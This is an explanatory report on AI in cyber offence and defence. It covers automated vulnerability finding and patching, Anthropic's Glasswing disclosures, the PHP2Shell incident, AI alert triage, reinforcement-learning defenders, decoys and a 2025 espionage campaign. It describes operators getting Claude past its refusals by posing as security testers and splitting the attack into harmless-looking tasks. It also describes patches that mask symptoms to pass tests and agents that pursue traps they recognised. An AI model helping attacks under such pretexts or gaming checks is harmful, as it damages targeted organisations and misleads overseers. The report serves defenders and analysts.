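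The argument from secrecy is weaker than it looks, at least for screening that people can notice, because the carnival-booth method works without knowledge of the profile. Inspectors can also check a system without making it public. Taipale (2007), who defended predictive tools before the same Senate committee that questioned Harper, proposed tamper-proof logs that would show courts and inspectors who had searched for what. An inspector who had these logs and knew what became of each lead could count the false alarms.

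## Finding and repairing software flaws automatically

Software is easier to search for hidden dangers than a population is, because a search program that flags code as faulty can run it on a test machine and check whether it breaks, without harming anybody. Cyber reasoning systems rely on such tests. These programs find vulnerabilities, prove they exist and write patches without human help.

### How a cyber reasoning system works

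Take a program that displays pictures. Each picture file begins with a number giving the picture's size, and the program sets aside that much memory before copying the picture in. If a file understates its size and the program doesn't check, the extra data spills into neighbouring memory, and an attacker may be able to use the spill to take control of the machine. A cyber reasoning system would deal with such a flaw in five steps:

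1. It compiles the program and indexes its code, so that later steps can look up what each function does and which other functions call it.
2. It searches for the flaw in two ways. A fuzzer feeds the program large numbers of randomly altered picture files and keeps those that reach code no earlier file reached. A language model reads the code, picks out suspicious places, such as a copy with no size check, and writes files meant to cause a fault there.
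3. It proves the flaw by finding a file that makes the program crash. For this it uses a version of the program with extra checks, which stop it as soon as it writes outside its memory.
4. A language model takes the crash report and the surrounding code, works out the cause and writes a patch. Here that might be one line comparing the two sizes.
5. It rebuilds the program, opens the same file again to confirm that the crash is gone, and runs the project's own tests to confirm that ordinary pictures still open. If a check fails, the model gets the error message and tries again.

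Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, studied the seven systems that reached the final of DARPA's latest contest and found that five combined both kinds of search. Even when files from the language model failed to cause a crash, they gave the fuzzer good starting points. The fuzzer recorded which parts of the code it reached, which helped guide the model's next attempts.

The crash in step three is strong proof of a flaw, because sound code doesn't write outside its memory, no matter what file it opens. Turning a crash into an exploit that controls the machine can take much more work. The check in step five is weaker. A project's tests cover only the behaviour somebody thought to test, so a patch can pass them all and still be wrong.

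### What language models added to the older methods

The machines in DARPA's 2016 Cyber Grand Challenge had no language models and worked on programs written for the contest, which ran on a custom operating system. The AI Cyber Challenge, which DARPA ran from 2023 to 2025, used real open-source software (programs whose code anyone may read and reuse), such as the download tool curl and the network analyser Wireshark. The machines looked for flaws that the organisers had planted, and no longer attacked each other. Most of the flaws were modelled on old vulnerabilities but newly written, so that they could not have been in any language model's training data.

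Seven of 42 teams reached the final in August 2025, where their systems ran for about 143 hours without human help. Each team could spend $85,000 on computing and $50,000 on language models.

To see how hard the planted flaws were to find, Zhang and colleagues ran an ordinary fuzzer on the same software under ideal conditions. It found 34 of the 63 flaws, including 30 of the 40 in C but only 4 of the 23 in Java. The finalists found 22 flaws that the fuzzer missed, 14 of them in Java. Zhang and colleagues attribute these additional finds mainly to language models, because one team added only language models to ordinary fuzzing and still found several of the 22.

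The fuzzer's random changes seldom produce a valid file in a complicated format. A randomly altered PDF with an embedded form, or an altered compressed file, will usually fail the program's first check and never reach the flaw. A language model can work out from the code what format the program expects, then write a short script that produces such a file. It also makes good use of hints. Fifteen of the 22 extra flaws were in tasks where the system was given a recent code change and had to examine only that change and whatever it affected. The models did badly where triggering the flaw required exact calculation, such as encrypting part of the input.

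### What the 2025 final showed

According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the finalists together found 54 planted flaws and patched 43. They submitted patches in an average of 45 minutes and spent an average of about $152 per competition task, not per repaired flaw.

Published percentages differ because DARPA first gave the number of planted flaws as 70, then corrected it to 63. The numbers of flaws found and patched did not change.

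| Counted against | Found (54) | Patched (43) |
|---|---|---|
| 70 planted flaws, as first announced | 77% | 61% |
| 63 planted flaws, as corrected | 86% | 68% |
| The 54 flaws found | – | 80% |

The teams patched 68% of all planted flaws, although DARPA in one place describes this figure as the share of identified flaws that they patched. At the semifinal a year earlier, the teams had found 37% and patched 25%. All these figures pool the teams' results, counting a flaw as found if any of the seven systems found it, so a single system would probably find and patch fewer.

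The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18, with patches for 11. Zhang and colleagues, who later had access to the contest's full records, count 25 in ten projects, with 12 patched. There are fewer of these than planted flaws, but they are better evidence that the method works outside a contest.

The winner, Team Atlanta, scored 393 points against 219 for Trail of Bits in second place. Zhang and colleagues found that it won mainly because its system kept running. Trail of Bits and Theori, which came third, were competitive early on, but their systems stopped working partway through. One of the other systems produced more than 1,200 proofs of a single flaw and then crashed when it ran out of resources. Another found many flaws but scored little for repairs because of a bug in the code that submitted its patches. The researchers estimate that a system that only applied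 basic techniques reliably would have finished in the top three. Nearly half of them work at Georgia Tech, which supplied members of the winning team, so they have some reason to favour this explanation, but the contest's records of when each system was active support it.

### Where automatic patches fail

Patching flaws was less reliable than finding them. Zhang and colleagues gave two simple patching agents a proof of each planted flaw, and two reviewers then read the patches that passed every automatic check. Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding tool, produced passing patches for 53 flaws, but the reviewers found no correct patch for 20 of them. The other agent produced passing patches for 57 flaws, but the reviewers found no correct patch for 26 of them.

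Some of these patches hid the symptom without fixing the cause. When a program went into an endless loop, for example, the agent limited the number of times the loop could run. Others blocked one route to the flaw and left another open. In an image library, a patch stopped the crash but gave pictures the wrong colours along their edges, an error that no test checked for. A few patches introduced new bugs.

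The accuracy of the full systems in the contest varied widely. About 84% of Team Atlanta's patches and 79% of Trail of Bits's were correct, but only 32% of Theori's and 23% of Fuzzing Brain's were. Shellphish had no incorrect patches, partly because it filtered strictly, running a fuzzer on each patched program for five minutes, and partly, the study suggests, because of which flaws it happened to patch. The more accurate systems tended to test a patch against several proofs of the same flaw. The two simple agents used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from February 2025, so newer models may well make fewer such mistakes. But a better model doesn't remove their cause, which is that nobody has written down everything the program is supposed to do.

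### The UK government's exercise

In 2026 the British government tried using frontier models to find flaws in its own software. Its Government Cyber Coordination Centre ran weekly sessions in which teams from nine public organisations scanned code the government had already published. In a month they identified 407 weaknesses, and the model use cost £13,000, according to the UK Government's *When AI Leaves the Lab*.

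One team passed each codebase through six AI agents in sequence, each challenging the previous agent's findings. One agent downgraded a finding after establishing that a backup mechanism was in place. A team member then checked every line and removed the false alarms. Another team first ran conventional scanning tools, then had a model use the results as leads and combine separate weaknesses into possible routes of attack.

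The most striking flaw was in a digital service whose code was on GitHub, a site where programmers share and edit code. Anyone could post a comment containing a hidden command, and the service's automated workflow would copy the comment into its settings and run the command. An attacker could have used this to steal passwords stored in the workflow and then alter the service's code. Scanners that look at one file at a time would probably miss such a flaw, because no single step is wrong by itself.

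The cost was about £32 per finding, excluding the staff who built the tools and checked the results. The 407 findings also include weaknesses that departments already knew about and had contained by other means, so finding a serious new flaw cost more than the average. The departments repaired all the critical flaws and found no sign that anyone had exploited any of the 407. The organisers concluded that how teams divided the work mattered more than which model they used, and that agents produced candidates far faster than people could check them.

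### What Claude Mythos Preview found and what maintainers fixed

Anthropic has run the largest search so far. In April 2026 it introduced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find zero-days (vulnerabilities with no fix yet) and write exploits for them by itself. Under Project Glasswing, the company gave selected companies and open-source groups access so they could repair their software before attackers had similar tools. By late May, Anthropic and these partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic* (2026). One partner, the internet company Cloudflare, found about 2,000 flaws in its products and rated 400 of them high or critical, according to TechTarget's *First month of Mythos Preview testing exposes 10K flaws*.

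Partners mostly repair their own products in private. For open-source software, Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count that combines Mythos Preview and its other Claude models. The figures below are from 2 November 2026.

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates produced by the models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
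| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

The 5,087 reports went to 680 projects. An outside firm had reviewed only 1,862 of them, and Anthropic sent the other 3,225 directly, with a warning that some may be false.

When Coopersmith (2026) copied the figures to a security mailing list in May, in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, 1,596 flaws had been reported and 97 patched. In about five months, the patched share has doubled from 6% to 12%, while the number of unpatched flaws has grown from about 1,500 to almost 4,500.

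VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), an analysis from a security company, finds only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger and calls that a "staggering failure" against 37,966 findings. Anthropic's own count is 629 patches, and the gap may exist because it reveals the details of a ledger entry only after a waiting period. The comparison with 37,966 is also unfair, because that figure counts every distinct crash or suspected flaw that a model produced, before anyone checked it, and maintainers can't fix flaws that nobody has reported to them.

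VulnCheck has a stronger case against Anthropic's claim that 94.2% of reviewed findings are real. It points out that Anthropic had marked more than 1,600 entries as duplicates and withdrawn another 419. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the rate counts as true both duplicates and flaws that maintainers decline to fix. So 94.2% may accurately measure how often a reviewed finding is a real bug, but it is a weaker measure of how often a report is worth a maintainer's time. The firms have also reviewed only a sixth of the candidates, giving priority to the most serious, and the rate may be lower among the rest.

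VulnCheck also found 442 entries in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities that it could credit to Anthropic, about 0.5% of those published in 2026. Attackers had exploited two of the 442. Most of the flaws may be of little use to attackers, or maintainers may have fixed them before anyone could attack. Another five months of data on the unpatched flaws would help distinguish between these explanations.

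### Why finding is not fixing

When someone reports a flaw in an open-source program, the maintainer who looks after the program has to reproduce the flaw, check whether somebody has already reported it, judge how serious it is, and write a patch that won't break other programs that depend on the code. Many maintainers are unpaid volunteers. By May, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75, according to eWeek's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos Flags 23K Potential Open-Source Security Flaws*. A serious flaw took about two weeks to fix, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down.

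False reports take as much time as true ones, at least until somebody has understood them. Poireault (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* that Anthropic said in October it was "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate these findings". Anthropic launched a service that lets maintainers request a scan and sort the results themselves, and it had already sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports to maintainers who had asked for every report.

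VulnCheck reports that curl's maintainers rejected 19 of 34 published findings as not being vulnerabilities, confirmed six as minor and had yet to assess the other nine. Results from one project don't show how good the reports are in general. When others have already searched a program carefully, few serious flaws remain, so by the base-rate formula a larger share of the alarms will be false. But maintainers of the most important programs can also expect the most reports.

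In August, TNW (2026) reported that Anthropic was putting $35 million of credits into a fund for open-source security, partly to pay for patching and for automating it. The credits can help by paying for model time, but Anthropic's patching tool still requires a person to approve every change. That rule is sensible because many automatic patches pass their tests but are wrong, though it means human review remains the slowest step.

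Large companies with paid engineers can patch much faster, but this leaves their customers with more patches to install. In May, Anthropic reported that Palo Alto Networks had put out a release with over five times as many patches as usual, that Microsoft expected its monthly batches to keep growing for some time, and that Oracle was repairing flaws several times faster than before. This surge is the patch wave. A hospital or a power company will want to test each patch before installing it, in case it stops something from working.

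Releasing a patch can make computers that don't yet have it less safe. An attacker can compare the new version of the program with the old and work out the flaw from what changed. Jim Reavis of the Cloud Security Alliance told TechTarget that a released patch gives an attacker "a complete blueprint" for an exploit. Software makers therefore try to keep a flaw secret until the fix is ready, usually for up to 90 days. They then publish both at once and hope that users install the fix before attackers develop an exploit.

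### The PHP flaws of October 2026

PHP, the programming language behind about 70% of websites, had nearly all of these difficulties. The PHP Foundation, which maintains it, has one full-time employee and 14 mostly part-time contractors, according to Tom's Hardware's *Lack of staff and funding likely led to the recent PHP security*.

When PHP runs out of memory while answering a web request, it jumps straight to its clean-up routine. If it was building a piece of data at the time, the clean-up routine treats the unfinished data as complete, as Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* explains. An attacker can craft a request to control the leftover bytes and run their own code on the server without a password. In a second flaw, PHP keeps a reference to memory it has already released, and a later request may use it. Researchers named the two flaws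 PHP2Shell.

A developer working for the foundation had noticed signs of the first problem in 2024. The fullest account of what followed is *PHP重大脆弱性は「始まり」に過ぎない？*, on the Japanese technology site @IT. Nobody could then see how to exploit the flaw, so the team dealt with clearer problems first. The proposed repairs required changes deep inside PHP and risked breaking existing programs, and the developers, who wanted consensus, couldn't agree on one.

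With AI, the PHP flaw proved easier to exploit than people had thought. A researcher at the security company Wiz said it had gone unrepaired because no attacker could use it, "at least, not a human one" (quoted from WIRED in The Vanguard USA's *PHP2Shell*). On 11 August 2026 researchers at Calif, another security company, reported a working attack, and OpenAI independently traced the same cause that day. Wiz reported further routes of attack on 24 August. A consultant told ITPro that Calif's researchers used a model but a human decided where to look (*The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders*). Mint's *Decade-old PHP bug puts websites at risk* reports that models helped Wiz find the flaws, turn the memory errors into exploits and test the patches.

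Three groups found the same flaws within two weeks, which suggests that an attacker with similar tools could have found them too. The PHP team then made the fix its first priority and planned to publish it on 22 October. Details began to spread on social media around 20 October, so the team brought the release forward by a day. Calif then accidentally published a video of its attack. Another company, Chainguard, released software containing the fix before the official announcement, so attackers could begin studying the fix before most users could install it.

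Some attackers seem to have started even earlier. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler's *PHP2Shell* (2026) mentions a recorded attempt on 17 October. Amazon said it didn't know how the attackers had learned of the flaws. After the announcement, Cloudflare saw tens of thousands of attempts in the first 45 minutes and then millions. The Indian Express' *PHP security alert* reported that the US National Security Agency advised owners who couldn't patch promptly to take their systems offline. In Britain, 32 government services went offline, largely as a precaution, and Australia's cyber agency took down the site that carried its advice on the flaws.

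Installing the patch took minutes on a current version of PHP, but nearly 73% of installations were running versions that the project no longer supported. The team took the unusual step of publishing minimal fixes for versions 7.4 to 8.1. Owners of older versions had to upgrade or get a fix from another supplier, and people who rented space on a shared server had to wait for its operator to act. Many who had patched couldn't easily confirm it, because the version number a server reports is unreliable. Cloudflare had an advantage because its filters sit between attackers and its customers' websites. It had switched on protection for all its customers, paying or not, about nine hours before the announcement.

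Three weeks later, ITPro counted millions of attempts but only a handful of confirmed break-ins, mainly through firewalls whose owners had left the administrator's page open to the internet. The attack is harder to carry out on a live server than in a demonstration because the attacker needs to know the exact version and build of PHP. More break-ins may still come to light, and the emergency measures probably prevented others, so we can't conclude from the low number that the warnings were exaggerated.

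The repair was also incomplete. On 23 October the PHP project announced a related flaw that affected even fully patched versions. Since July its security team had published 15 genuine vulnerabilities and handled more than 100 reports that were invalid, repeated or impossible to reproduce. The foundation called the two-year delay a structural failure and is changing its rules so that developers who can't agree on a repair can decide by majority vote.

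## Detecting and expelling intruders automatically

Some intruders will get in anyway, through unpatched flaws or with stolen passwords. The defender then has to detect and remove them before they reach anything valuable. Software already does most of the detection, and vendors are now adding language models to help interpret alarms and decide how to respond, work that analysts used to do by hand.

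### One alarm from start to finish

Suppose a criminal buys an accounts clerk's password. At 2:10 a.m. he logs in as her from a rented server abroad, copies a hacking tool onto her office computer, and uses it to connect to the company's file server.

Three machines record what the intruder did. The remote-access gateway logs the sign-in, the clerk's computer logs a new program, and the file server logs the connection. A collector copies these records to a central store, but a forgotten printer or a contractor's laptop may keep no useful logs to copy. An intruder with administrator rights may also switch logging off. Storage costs money, so companies delete old logs, sometimes before they learn that anyone broke in.

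None of the three records is alarming alone, since clerks travel, computers get new programs and people open file servers. Another program therefore links events that share an account, a machine or an address within a certain time, and groups these three into a single incident. This works like following links from a terrorist suspect and has the same weakness. If the linking is too loose, one busy server ties hundreds of unrelated events together, but if it is too strict, an intruder can escape by switching accounts or waiting three weeks between steps.

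A language model then sorts the incidents. It receives the linked events with some background, such as the clerk's job and how analysts closed similar cases. It then writes a summary and rates the urgency. It can use details that a fixed rule would miss, such as a calendar entry showing that the clerk is at a conference in that country. It passes on urgent cases and closes those it rates as harmless.

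If the model sends a harmless case to an analyst, the analyst loses a few minutes and sees the error, but if it closes a real intrusion, probably nobody will look at that case again. A company can have people recheck a random sample of closed cases, but if one closed case in 10,000 is a real intrusion, they would have to recheck about 30,000 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. Staging break-ins and counting how many the model closes takes less work, but it only tests the model on attacks that the testers thought of.

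An AI agent searches the logs to investigate the remaining cases. It might check whether the account has ever signed in from that network, which other machines have run the same file, and whether the file server sent out an unusual amount of data afterwards. Each answer determines the next search. The agent needs permission to read almost everything, and it can't find evidence that no machine recorded. It may also settle on a wrong explanation early and write a convincing report of it. The National Academies warn that generative AI offers no clear guarantees about its behaviour, and that errors can spread through automated workflows. Here, the agent would start its investigation from the sorting model's summary, even if that summary was wrong. Analysts can catch such errors more easily if every statement in the report links to the log record behind it.

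The last step is the response, and every option has a price if the alarm was false.

| Response | What it stops | What the intruder may keep | Cost if the alarm was false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut the clerk's computer off from the network | The tool on that computer | Access to the file server | She can't work until somebody reconnects it |
| Block the foreign address | Connections from that server | The password, which he can use from another server | Others who share the address lose access |
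| Revoke the password and end open sessions | Logins in her name | Other accounts he has stolen | She has to prove who she is |
| Restore the computer from a clean copy | Anything he installed on it | The password | She loses unsaved work |

The order of these steps also matters. If the defender blocks the intruder's address before changing the password, the intruder learns he has been noticed while the password still works. Restoring the computer too early can destroy the evidence of what he did.

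Automatic response is older than language models. Rice, Park and Kwasinski note in *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures* (2026) that companies already use playbooks, fixed instructions that isolate or restore a machine without human approval when a particular signature appears. A playbook is predictable, but it treats a receptionist's laptop and a hospital's pharmacy server alike unless somebody has written an exception. An agent could take the difference into account, but it would be harder to predict.

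### Why learned detectors did badly in real networks

By 2010 researchers had published many anomaly detectors based on machine learning, but companies still relied almost entirely on signatures. The network security researchers Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson tried to explain this in *Outside the Closed World* (2010).

They mainly argued that machine learning is better at recognising things like those it has already seen than at recognising something new. Unlike a spam filter, which has plenty of spam to learn from, an anomaly detector has no examples of attacks, so it works only if its training data covers everything that ordinary activity can include. But real networks keep producing new kinds of harmless activity, and the volume of traffic and the mix of programs behind it can change enormously from one hour to the next.

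Mistakes also have unusually serious consequences. A shopper can ignore a bad book recommendation, but somebody has to investigate a false alarm. The alert shows only that something is unusual, and the investigator needs to know whether it is an attack, a problem Sommer and Paxson called the semantic gap. They added that researchers could hardly measure progress, because companies keep their traffic private and the standard public test data came from simulations Lincoln Laboratory ran in the late 1990s. They advised researchers to choose a narrow task and to find out why a detector works, as well as how often.

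Two of these problems have become smaller. Security companies now monitor millions of customers' machines and collect enough real attacks to train classifiers. They also take more of their data from the machines themselves, where a log can show which program opened which file, which is much closer to what an operator wants to know than a count of packets. Language models narrow the semantic gap further by explaining alerts in plain words, although a fluent explanation may have little to do with why the detector raised the alarm.

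Errors still do harm, and shared data is still lacking. Ordinary activity may also be getting harder to define, because many companies now run their own AI agents, which work through the night, try unfamiliar commands and open hundreds of files in a minute. A detector trained on the activity of office workers can easily mistake these legitimate agents for intruders.

### Training a defender in a simulated network

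The detectors described so far all learn to score events, and a person or a playbook determines the response. Reinforcement learning trains a program to choose the response by trial and error. The *state* is everything true of the network at a given moment, including which machines the intruder controls. The program receives only partial information about the state, through unreliable alerts. Its *actions* include examining a machine, removing a malicious program and restoring a machine from a clean copy. After each step it receives a *reward*, a number that falls when the intruder does damage or when the defence disrupts legitimate work.

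The program's policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action for any set of observations. In a game of *T* steps with rewards *r₁* to *r_T*, training searches for the policy with the highest expected total:

**E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T]**

The program plays thousands of games, and after each batch the training procedure makes the actions that led to better totals more likely. Training on a live network would mean letting intruders in thousands of times and shutting down healthy machines to see what happens, so researchers use simulators.

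The best-known tests are the CAGE challenges, public contests in which defenders face scripted attackers in a simulator called CybORG. *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment* (2023) explains that the first two contests used a small company network and the third a network of drones. The fourth uses a larger company network and a team of defending agents. The contests score defenders mostly through penalties, so the best possible score is usually zero.

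Reinforcement learning did well from the start. According to *Beyond CAGE* (2022), the winner of the first contest trained one policy against an attacker called BLine, another against one called Meander, and a third to choose between them. *Autonomous Network Defence using Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an account of a winning entry, reports average scores of −8.09 against BLine and −4.58 against Meander in games of 100 steps. Since a defender lost 10 points for each step the attacker held the most important server, the paper concludes that on average the attacker never held it. The averages don't quite prove this, because a defender that lost the server for ten steps in 8% of games and was otherwise perfect would also average about −8.

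Choosing between two trained policies also works only if the intruder behaves like one of the two scripts. A real one may do neither.

### What a CAGE score leaves out

Rice and colleagues audited the fourth challenge using KEEP and H-MARL Expert, the two defenders that other researchers usually compare their own with. They closely reproduced both published scores, getting about −191 for KEEP and −131 for H-MARL, and then examined what the scores consist of.

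The simulator deducts one point every time a defender orders a machine restored, a penalty missing from the challenge's published reward tables. This penalty accounts for 41% of KEEP's losses and for about 40 of the 51 points between KEEP and H-MARL in a direct comparison. A penalty is reasonable because restoring a machine interrupts somebody's work. But a reader of the score table would take H-MARL's lead for better protection, when most of it comes from ordering fewer restores. By KEEP's own criterion, only 45.6% of its restores were correct.

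The simulator also drops any order a defender gives while its previous action is still running, without reporting an error. If the dropped order was a restore, the simulator deducts points for it anyway. KEEP and H-MARL avoid this by reading a signal that the challenge's documentation doesn't include among a defender's observations. When Rice and colleagues switched off that check, KEEP lost almost 100 more points per game. A newcomer who followed the documentation could lose points the same way and blame the learning method.

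Chance also affects the scores. Two identical copies of KEEP differed by as much as 14.9 points over the same 100 games, while only 4.65 points separated first and second place on the contest's leaderboard. The auditors also repaired some faults in the training program and retrained KEEP from scratch three times, and the resulting scores ranged from about −317 to −190.

The audit's most worrying result came from changing the attacker. The standard attacker moves according to fixed probabilities. Once it fully controls a machine, it may spend half its moves looking for other machines and the rest doing damage. Rice and colleagues wrote a version that takes control faster, returns to machines it already holds, and spends 95% of its moves on damage once it has full control. KEEP's average loss rose from 187 to 1,116 points and H-MARL's from 136 to 843, both roughly sixfold increases. This shows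 that a good score against the standard attacker guarantees little about performance against a different one. It doesn't prove that the defenders had learned to beat only one opponent, because some of the increase is unavoidable when the new attacker does more harm from every machine it holds.

A real network is harder still to defend, because it contains unlisted machines, employees who complain when their computers are taken offline, and intruders with many more possible moves. Rice and colleagues know of no company that uses a response policy learned by reinforcement learning on a live network. The CAGE results show that a program can learn a sensible sequence of responses under fixed rules, but they are poor evidence that it should be allowed to run a hospital's network.

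### AI attackers against AI defenders

Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, avoided some of these problems by using real software and unscripted attackers. They ran 23 matches on Hack The Box, a platform for hacking contests. In each match, two teams received identical Linux machines with security flaws. Each team ran two AI agents for 15 minutes, one to attack the other team's machine and one to defend its own. All the agents used Claude Sonnet 4, a model from May 2025. The platform deducted points when a team's services stopped working.

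| Outcome | Teams (of 46) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The attacking agent got into the opponent's machine | 13 | 28.3% |
| The defending agent patched at least one flaw | 25 | 54.3% |
| It patched a flaw and all services stayed up | 11 | 23.9% |
| It did both and no intruder got in | 7 | 15.2% |

The 54.3% is the share of teams that patched something. Nobody could calculate the share of flaws they patched, because Hack The Box doesn't publish a list of the flaws in each machine.

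If attack and defence were equally successful, a gap as large as that between 54.3% and 28.3% would arise by chance only about 2% of the time. The gap was no longer statistically significant when the defenders also had to keep their services running. In 14 of the 25 cases where an agent patched a flaw, some service was down for part of the match. The defending agents often changed working settings, such as those for remote login, and people sometimes had to redirect them to the task.

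Balassone and colleagues describe the stricter results as near-parity, but 46 teams are too few to establish that. The difference between the rates of break-ins and of patches that kept services intact could plausibly be anywhere from 14 percentage points in the defenders' favour to 22 in the attackers'. The tasks also weren't equivalent, because a defender started with the administrator's password to its machine and had to repair any one flaw, whereas the attacker started with only an address. Twelve matches were draws, usually because neither side captured anything.

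Balassone and Mayoral-Vilches also have a commercial interest, because they work for Alias Robotics, which develops the software that ran the agents. Their paper ends by urging defenders to adopt it. *Certifying Ghosts* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2026) cites the same experiment as evidence that AI defenders "out-patch attackers", in support of its call for agents to run security continuously. The original paper deserves some credit for reporting the stricter measures, which weaken the company's case. Its most useful finding is how often hurried repairs broke something, which is also a risk when isolating machines and revoking passwords.

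Newer models are better at breaking in. The Straits Times' *Decoys, safe AI hacking help cyberdefenders counter AI-powered attacks* reports that all ten frontier models tested by the security company Ensign InfoSecurity in 2026 broke into its test system, which Ensign called a trivial task. At least half then had trouble stealing passwords and moving consistently from one system to another. If that holds in real networks, a defender's best chance of catching an AI intruder is after the break-in, while it is looking for its next step.

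### Why AI agents take the bait

Decoys, such as a planted file of passwords, are meant for that moment.

The security company Horizon3 tested whether AI models fall for such bait. Its white paper, *Hacking the Hackers* (2026), summarises a study by Prinos, Brush and Denton, who gave 21 models 174 written queries showing what a hacker might see while exploring a target, such as a list of files or a web server's reply. Some lines were harmless, some revealed real weaknesses and some were traps. The models fell for the traps 78.5% of the time, compared with 37% for 47 human hackers in an earlier study.

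The models often identified a trap in their written reasoning, and when they did, they attacked it anyway 73% of the time. Claude Opus 4.8 named traps in 98% of its reasoning and still attacked 73% of them. Horizon3's chief executive, Snehal Antani, told The Straits Times that models learn from public security data, where finding a file of passwords is a reason to open it.

A simpler explanation may be that the models marked items very readily. They also picked out 77.6% of the real weaknesses, against 44% for the humans, so they chose traps and real weaknesses at almost the same rate. Marking one more line on a questionnaire carries no penalty, whereas an intruder in a live network may lose all access after touching one decoy. The 78.5% is therefore a vendor's figure for how models answer written questions, and a cautious attacker's agent could avoid more of the traps.

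Horizon3 also found that decoys had no clear effect on the models' attacks on real weaknesses. With human hackers, decoys reduced such attacks by 22%. An AI agent can try the fake password and the real one within the same second, so a decoy is useful against AI as an alarm, and only if something responds to it quickly.

### Decoys in a working defence

In *Optional Traps*, Ghifiardi (2026) tested actual AI agents against decoys that triggered an automatic response. In his first trials, a small model attacked a server that leaked a real key through a page meant for programmers and had decoys planted elsewhere. The agent took the real key and exported the protected records in six requests, ignoring the decoys because it had no reason to look beyond the key.

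He then moved the bait to where the leak had been and ran 60 sessions with another small model. With the leak open, the agent stole the records in all 20 sessions. When he closed the leak, it failed in all 20. When he replaced the real key with a fake one, it also failed in all 20, but in 19 of them it tried the fake key and the server cut it off. Closing the leak was enough to prevent the theft, but the decoy also exposed the attempt, which matters because an intruder who fails unnoticed can try another way in.

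The response can be quick and affect only the attacker. In a separate test on Google's cloud, after an attacker logged in to a decoy, the system refused the attacker's next request within about 0.3 seconds, while a legitimate user completed all 100 of its requests. These were single runs on a small, artificial system, so a company's system might not respond as quickly.

One of Ghifiardi's trials also casts doubt on the assumption that harmless users never touch a decoy. A legitimate AI agent had the correct key in its instructions, but it found the decoy key, used that instead and lost its access. At a company with thousands of its own agents, decoys may produce far more false alarms than they did when only people used the network. Ghifiardi recommends responses that the defender can easily undo, and his own system blocked a client for 15 minutes.

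Amazon has used decoys at a much larger scale for years. Its MadPot system has tens of thousands of sensors that pose as ordinary servers on the internet. In *How AWS threat intelligence deters threat actors* (2023), the company wrote that scanners usually find a new sensor within about 90 seconds, and that the first attempt to break in follows about three minutes later. Of some 100 million contacts a day, it classed about 500,000 as malicious. Most contacts with a decoy on the open internet are therefore harmless, whereas a decoy deep inside a private network should receive hardly any contact at all.

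In November 2025 Amazon reported that MadPot had recorded attacks on a flaw in Citrix's network equipment before the flaw became public. Its analysts investigated those attacks and found the same intruder using an unknown flaw in a Cisco product. No signature could have caught either attack. This is better evidence of decoys working against real intruders than a questionnaire is, but it comes from Amazon itself and doesn't show how AI agents in particular respond to decoys.

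Attackers will adapt, and *Say Shibboleth* (2026) notes that attacking agents can recognise and avoid decoys. Some defenders build traps around the weaknesses of language models. In *Cloak, Honey, Trap*, Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky exploit the models' biases and limited memory, and catch agents in loops. Others plant hidden instructions that order the agent to stop or reveal itself, but developers increasingly train models to resist them. These tricks may stop working when a new model comes out, but a fake password doesn't depend on them.

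Tracebit (2026), a company that sells decoys and admits its bias, argues that it will be very hard to train a model that attacks well and never falls for decoys, because an attacker in an unfamiliar network has to follow promising leads. The argument is sound up to a point, since real passwords do sit in badly named files and an agent that avoids every suspicious file will miss some of them. But an attacker can accept that loss, or send one agent ahead to test for decoys while holding the others back, much as a terrorist group could send a member on a trial flight. Even Antani, who said that well-placed decoys could make AI attackers "completely obsolete", told The Straits Times that a capable attacker may still recognise them, and that companies also need patches and limits on access.

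## When AI agents attacked and AI helped defend, 2025 to 2026

Between September 2025 and November 2026, defenders faced attacks by AI agents outside contests and simulators. The best-documented cases are an espionage campaign run through Anthropic's Claude, an intrusion at the AI platform Hugging Face by agents that OpenAI was testing, and a series of break-ins using a free tool called ARTEX.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

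In mid-September 2025, Anthropic found that someone was using Claude Code to break into organisations' networks. It published its account two months later in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). The company blames a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it calls GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

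Anthropic trains Claude to refuse such work. The operators got round this by posing as employees of security firms testing their clients' defences, and by dividing the attack into small tasks that each looked legitimate. Tech Against Terrorism later found the same weakness when it presented violent requests as research. A model that assesses one task at a time is unlikely to detect the whole attack, but the company that runs it can review everything an account has done. Anthropic says the sustained activity eventually triggered its detection systems, but doesn't explain which signal triggered them or how long the operators had been active by then.

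Over the next ten days Anthropic's staff worked out how far the operation reached. They banned accounts as they found them, notified affected organisations and shared what they learned with the authorities. They also used Claude extensively to analyse the records. Afterwards the company improved its classifiers for detecting hacking and began prototyping systems to catch autonomous attacks earlier.

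Banning an attacker's account stops him from using the AI model but doesn't remove him from a network he has already entered. Anthropic found signs that GTG-1002 had passed its network access to other teams for longer operations. Only the victims could expel those teams, and they had to learn of the break-in first.

### How much of the work the AI did

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work by itself. People chose the targets and approved the move from exploring a network to attacking it, the use of stolen passwords, and the final choice of data to take. The best evidence for the estimate is the operation's speed. At its peak, it made several requests a second, too many for a person to direct one by one.

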